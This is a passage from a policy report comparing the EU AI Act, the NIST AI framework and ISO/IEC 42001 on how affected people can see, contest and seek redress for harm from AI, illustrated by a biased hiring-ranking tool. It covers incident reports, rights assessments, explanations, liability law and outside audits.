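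Defenders can reply that fines influence companies before the sale as well as after it. Suppose properly testing and repairing the ranking tool would cost €60,000 and the maximum fine were €3 million. A company that cared only about money would do the work if it thought the chance of being caught and fined the maximum was above 2%. But authorities will rarely impose the maximum, and with a fine of €300,000 the threshold would rise to 20%. Lost sales during a withdrawal would add to the deterrent, but the argument still depends on authorities having enough staff to make detection likely.

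A second reply is that some faults appear only in use. A notified body that examined the tool in January couldn't know how recruiters would use it in June, or what the next update would do. An authority can test the version that employers have. Self-assessment under the AI Act also produces a file, and officials in Munich could see from it which test was missing. This is an advantage over the NIST framework, under which the company would have been free to keep no record.

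These replies justify enforcement after the sale, but not as a substitute for an outside check before it. A fine comes too late for a rejected applicant, and a recall can't undo a cyberattack. Later enforcement works best where harm is reversible and officials test products without waiting for complaints. For hiring tools, the Bundesnetzagentur could choose systems at random from the EU database and repeat their bias tests. With 1,000 such tools in the database, each would have a 2% chance of being tested in a given year if the agency tested 20, and a 20% chance if it tested 200.

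## What affected people and the public can see and contest

An authority that tests 20 hiring tools a year will miss most of the biased ones, so much depends on whether applicants, journalists and researchers can spot them. The AI Act gives the public a database entry for each tool and gives rejected applicants a right to an explanation from the employer, but it doesn't give either group access to the bias tests. The NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 encourage some openness towards the people a system affects, but those people can't enforce it.

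### Accountability and responsibility

The political scientist Mark Bovens defined *accountability* in 2007 as a relationship in which one party must explain and justify its conduct to another. The second party can ask questions and pass judgement, and the first may face consequences. The maker of the applicant-ranking tool is accountable in this sense to a market surveillance authority, which can demand its documentation and order a recall, but not to an applicant, whose letter it can ignore.

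Companies often use "accountability" to mean assigning responsibility to their own staff. NIST's "accountability structures", under the Govern function, are teams and individuals with clear roles and training, and the ISO/IEC 42001 controls on internal organisation serve a similar purpose. Signatories to the code of practice for general-purpose models make a similar commitment. The European Commission explains in its October report that they must give the people responsible for systemic risk enough staff, money, information and computing power.

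If the ranking tool's maker appoints a head of fairness, her colleagues know who should have caught a missing bias test. This can help outsiders indirectly, because an authority that asks about the test will find someone who can answer. But she is accountable to her employer, and an applicant may never learn that she exists.

### What the public can read

Article 71 of the AI Act requires the EU database to be public, easy to navigate and machine-readable. Under Annex VIII, as Osborne Clarke reproduces it, the ranking tool's entry must state its purpose, the countries where it is on sale and, briefly, what data it uses and how it works. The provider must also supply its declaration of conformity and its instructions for use. For applicants, the instructions are the most useful part because they must state the tool's tested accuracy and known risks. Article 13 entitles only the employer to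 them, but anyone will be able to read them in the database.

A journalist could use the database to compare the stated accuracy of 50 hiring tools, but she couldn't read the tests behind those figures, which are in the technical documentation. She couldn't look up which private employers use a tool either, because only public authorities and those acting for them must register their use. A city hospital's entry, for example, would include a summary of its fundamental rights assessment.

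Systems for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control are registered in a secure section of the EU database that only the Commission and certain national authorities can see. Even these entries omit the description of how the system works, the instructions for use and the summary of the rights assessment. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a smuggler could exploit the details of a system that selects lorries for inspection. But publishing the number of such systems by country and purpose would hardly help smugglers, and the people these systems assess usually cannot avoid them.

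The voluntary documents require much less publication:

| | Open to the public | Open to authorities, auditors or customers | Inside the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, for the ranking tool | Database entry, declaration of conformity, instructions for use | Technical documentation, data sets, incident reports | Internal discussions, unless an authority demands them |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Certificate's status and scope, normally on request; AI policy, as appropriate | Risk and impact assessments, internal audits, statement of applicability | Records outside the auditor's sample |
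| NIST framework | Nothing compulsory | Nothing compulsory | Whatever the company chooses not to share |

NIST recommends more openness than the last row suggests. Its outcomes include telling affected communities about incidents and letting them report problems and appeal results. They also include consulting those communities during assessments, but only "as necessary per organizational risk tolerance", so the company decides when to ask them. The ISO/IEC 42001 controls include a way for outsiders to report harm and a plan for telling users about incidents, though the users of a hiring tool are employers and their recruiters. A company that drops either control has to give a reason to its auditor, but not to applicants.

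### Reports of serious incidents

Under Article 73, a provider must report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority of the country where it happened. The report is due as soon as the provider finds a link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between its system and the incident, and normally no later than 15 days after the provider or the deployer becomes aware of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

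A German employer might discover on 1 March that the ranking tool has put every applicant over 60 at the bottom of the list. If this breaches discrimination law, the provider must report it to the authority by 16 March, though the first report can be incomplete. The provider must then investigate, and it may not change the tool in a way that could hide the cause before it has informed the authority. The authority must act within seven days and inform equality bodies and the Commission, but nobody has to tell the applicants.

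The provider is the first to judge whether an incident is reportable. That is easy when a machine injures someone, but harder when women's shortlisting rate falls from 85% to 74% of men's, because the provider must decide whether the gap amounts to unlawful discrimination. The European Commission has drafted guidance with practical examples and a reporting template. According to Hunton's *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance*, consultation on the draft began on 26 September 2025, almost two months after the Act's deadline for issuing the guidance. The Commission does not appear to have published a final version by early December 2026.

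The Commission wants serious-incident reports to build public trust, but Article 73 of the EU AI Act doesn't require anyone to publish them. Other regulators are more open. In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) point to US databases of harm from medicines, medical devices and aviation, and propose a national system in which outsiders could report harm from algorithms. They cite evidence that complaints about nursing homes predicted the results of later inspections. They also warn that people in poorer neighbourhoods tend to report some problems less often, so a regulator that relied only on complaints could neglect those who most need its help.

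### Assessments of fundamental rights

Article 27 requires public bodies and providers of public services to assess an AI system's effects on fundamental rights. The duty also applies to companies that use AI to score people's credit or to price life and health insurance. A bank must therefore assess a system that decides who gets a €5,000 loan, but a car manufacturer that uses AI to rank 10,000 job applicants a year does not have to.

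The fundamental rights impact assessment must cover the likely harms, human oversight, how often the deployer will use the system, and how people can complain. The deployer can reuse an earlier assessment in similar cases. Since the Digital Omnibus, the deployer can also refer to its data protection impact assessment or copy parts of it. The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* announces a consultation on the questionnaire that deployers will fill in.

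Article 27 doesn't require deployers to consult anyone the system affects. In 2023, Parliament wanted the duty to cover deployers of nearly all Annex III systems, and wanted larger deployers to involve representatives of the affected groups and give them six weeks to respond. The final Act only suggests, in a recital, that deployers could involve such representatives. Data protection law goes slightly further by requiring organisations to seek the views of the people concerned "where appropriate".

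Raji and colleagues argue that internal assessments tend to follow the concerns of regulators and customers and can favour problems that are easy to measure. A hospital's managers might check the ranking tool for bias against women but overlook deaf applicants, whom the tool marks down for having no telephone experience. An association of deaf people would probably raise this immediately.

Impact assessment forms can be designed and tested by a narrow group of professionals. In *Co-designing an AI Impact Assessment Report Template with AI Practitioners*, Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues (2024) built one template for the AI Act, the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001. They designed it with 14 practitioners and six compliance experts, then evaluated it with eight practitioners and five experts. These participants suited a study of whether professionals could use the form, but the study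 can't show whether the form covers what a rejected applicant would want to know.

Participation has practical problems. Job applicants don't form a group that can elect a spokesperson, and a works council represents people who already have jobs. Consulting a few organisations can also become a formality. CADE's *ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights publish guide* describes a non-binding guide meant to keep rights assessments from becoming paperwork, and *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026), which is also non-binding, treats participation as part of the method.

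Civil society is better represented at EU level. Uuk reports that in November the Act's Advisory Forum elected Laura Lázaro Cabrera, of the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, as one of its two co-chairs. The forum advises on the Act in general, so it can't replace consultation about a particular hospital's tool.

### The right to complain and the right to an explanation

Under Article 85, anyone with grounds to think that somebody has breached the Act can complain to a market surveillance authority. A trade union or a researcher could therefore complain about the ranking tool without being a victim of it. The AI Office can also act on complaints about the systems it supervises. EU whistleblower law protects employees who report breaches, which matters because an engineer at the company may be the only person who has seen a failed bias test.

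The authority must take complaints "into account" in its market surveillance, but Article 85 doesn't require it to investigate each one or reply by a set date. Data protection law is stronger because it lets a person go to court if the data protection authority doesn't report on a complaint within three months.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation if a deployer bases a decision on the output of a high-risk Annex III system. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. A rejected job application should normally qualify. The employer must then clearly explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article sets no deadline for the explanation and doesn't entitle the applicant to see the system's documentation.

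Suppose 600 people apply for an engineering job, the tool ranks one woman 143rd, and the recruiters read only the top 40 applications. A meaningful explanation would include these facts and show that the tool had counted her as having two years' experience. If she has eight, she can ask the employer to correct the error.

She is much less likely to find a bias against women in general. In the earlier Munich example, the tool shortlisted 20% of men and 12% of women. If 50 men and 50 women compared their letters, they might find that ten men and six women had been shortlisted. A gap that large would arise by chance more than a quarter of the time, even if the tool treated both groups equally. With 1,000 of each, chance would be very unlikely to explain the gap, but applicants can't easily find that many others. An explanation of one decision is therefore a poor substitute for access to the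 test results.

Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. Data protection law gives people "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions. In the SCHUFA case of 2023, the EU Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. The same reasoning might cover a ranking if recruiters never look below the top 40. In the Dun & Bradstreet Austria case of 2025, the Court held that a company can't refuse to provide this information just by citing trade secrets. It must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which weighs the person's right to it against the company's interest in secrecy.

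The right in Article 86 has formally applied since August 2026, but the rules that classify the ranking tool as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. The exemption for older systems also seems to remove the right. If the maker first sold the tool in November 2027 and never significantly changed its design, applicants in 2029 would have to rely on data protection law.

### Who pays for the harm

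Neither a complaint nor an explanation brings compensation. In September 2022, the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to help people sue over harm from AI under national fault-based rules. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. If a claimant proved that a company had breached a duty and showed that the AI system's output had caused the harm, courts could also have presumed that the breach led to the output, as long as the claimant showed this was reasonably likely. The Commission gave discrimination in recruitment as an example of a claim the directive would help. In February 2025, it announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so that October.

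The new Product Liability Directive has become law, and it covers products that companies put on the EU market from 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product. The injured person must prove a defect, the damage and the link between them, but doesn't have to prove that the maker was careless.

If software for detecting tumours misses one, the patient can ask a court to order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, and the court will presume a defect if the maker refuses. The court will also presume a defect if the software did not meet a mandatory safety requirement, possibly one in the AI Act, meant to prevent that kind of harm. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the patient may have to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely. When the maker is outside the EU, the patient can also sue the importer or, in some cases, the authorised representative.

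The rejected engineer gets almost nothing from this directive. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of private data, but not discrimination or purely financial loss on their own. She could claim if a faulty application portal deleted the family photos on her laptop, but she couldn't claim for the €60,000 job she was refused.

EU discrimination law already gives claimants part of what the withdrawn directive offered, which opponents of a separate AI liability law can cite. Once an applicant shows facts that suggest discrimination, the employer has to prove that there was none. But she first has to find those facts. An order to disclose the tool's test results would have helped her most, and the Product Liability Directive provides such orders mainly to people with other kinds of harm.

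### The case for outside auditors

An outside researcher can look for patterns that no single applicant could detect. According to Raji and colleagues, NIST tested face recognition for years without measuring differences between demographic groups. After an independent audit called Gender Shades drew attention to the problem, NIST found that the software could misidentify Asian and African American people up to 100 times as often as white men.

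Audits that a company commissions can miss a great deal. When HireVue, which sells hiring software, commissioned an audit from the consultancy ORCAA, ORCAA reviewed the documentation of one candidate assessment but didn't independently evaluate the data or models. People who wanted to read the results had to sign a non-disclosure agreement. Pymetrics, another seller of hiring tools, helped its auditors choose their questions. Researchers without a company's permission face other obstacles. Facebook sent a cease-and-desist order to New York University researchers who were studying its advertising algorithm.

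Raji and colleagues propose that an oversight board vet auditors and set rules for their independence, and that a public registry hold summaries of audit results. They would let journalists, law firms and public interest groups conduct audits, as well as academics. Their evidence comes mainly from other US industries, and they acknowledge that it is selective.

A testing interface would let outsiders check a hiring tool while avoiding most of the risk companies object to, that trade secrets or applicants' personal data could be exposed. A researcher could submit 2,000 invented CVs and receive a score for each without seeing the source code or any real applications. NIST already tests companies' face recognition software without publishing how the software works.

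Security is a stronger objection to publication for general-purpose models, because a report that explains how to get past a model's safeguards could help attackers. Software companies face a similar problem and often fix a flaw before researchers publish it. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes a comparable system for AI, with standard flaw reports and legal protection for researchers who follow the rules. Brundage and colleagues (2026) propose giving auditors of leading AI companies deep but secure access to non-public information.

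Cost depends heavily on scope. Raji and colleagues cite an average of $2.2 million for a listed US company to comply with financial reporting rules, and warn that broad "ethics audits" could be expensive for start-ups. A narrow test is much cheaper. Scoring the 2,000 invented CVs at ten cents each would cost the company €200, plus staff time.

The EU's Digital Services Act already gives vetted researchers access to some internal data of the largest online platforms, but the AI Act has no equivalent for hiring tools. The closest provision is Article 77, which lets an equality body ask the market surveillance authority to organise a test if the documents are not enough to establish whether discrimination occurred. Lawmakers could extend this by giving vetted researchers a testing interface for tools that rank people. The case for this seems strong because the objections about secrecy and cost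 mostly concern source code and broad audits, which such testing would not require.

### What a rejected applicant can do

In Germany, an employer must tell an engineer who applies for a job in 2028 that it uses the ranking tool. She can then read the tool's instructions in the EU database, ask the employer for an explanation and complain to the authority. If the instructions state that the tool is less accurate for women, she can cite them in a discrimination claim. She has to act quickly, because the deadline for such claims has traditionally been two months, and Article 86 sets no deadline for the employer's explanation.

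If the employer tells her nothing, she may still have a case. In Meister (2012), which concerned a rejected job applicant in Germany, the EU Court of Justice held that the applicant had no right to know whom the employer had hired, but that an employer's refusal to disclose any information could count as evidence of discrimination.

If the tool's maker has an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, the engineer can complain to the certifier and, if the maker has a reporting channel for outsiders, report the problem there. She has no right to see the impact assessment, even though it covers effects on people like her.

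A job applicant in Houston has no rights under the NIST framework, and Texas's AI act doesn't require a private employer to tell her that it uses AI in hiring. Her best way to get evidence is to sue, because US courts can order each side to hand over relevant documents. Derek Mobley sued Workday for discrimination after applying unsuccessfully for more than 100 jobs through its software. In May 2025, a federal judge in California let his age discrimination claim proceed on behalf of other applicants over 40. This procedural ruling allowed applicants who had been rejected separately to pursue the claim together. The judge did not find that the software had discriminated.
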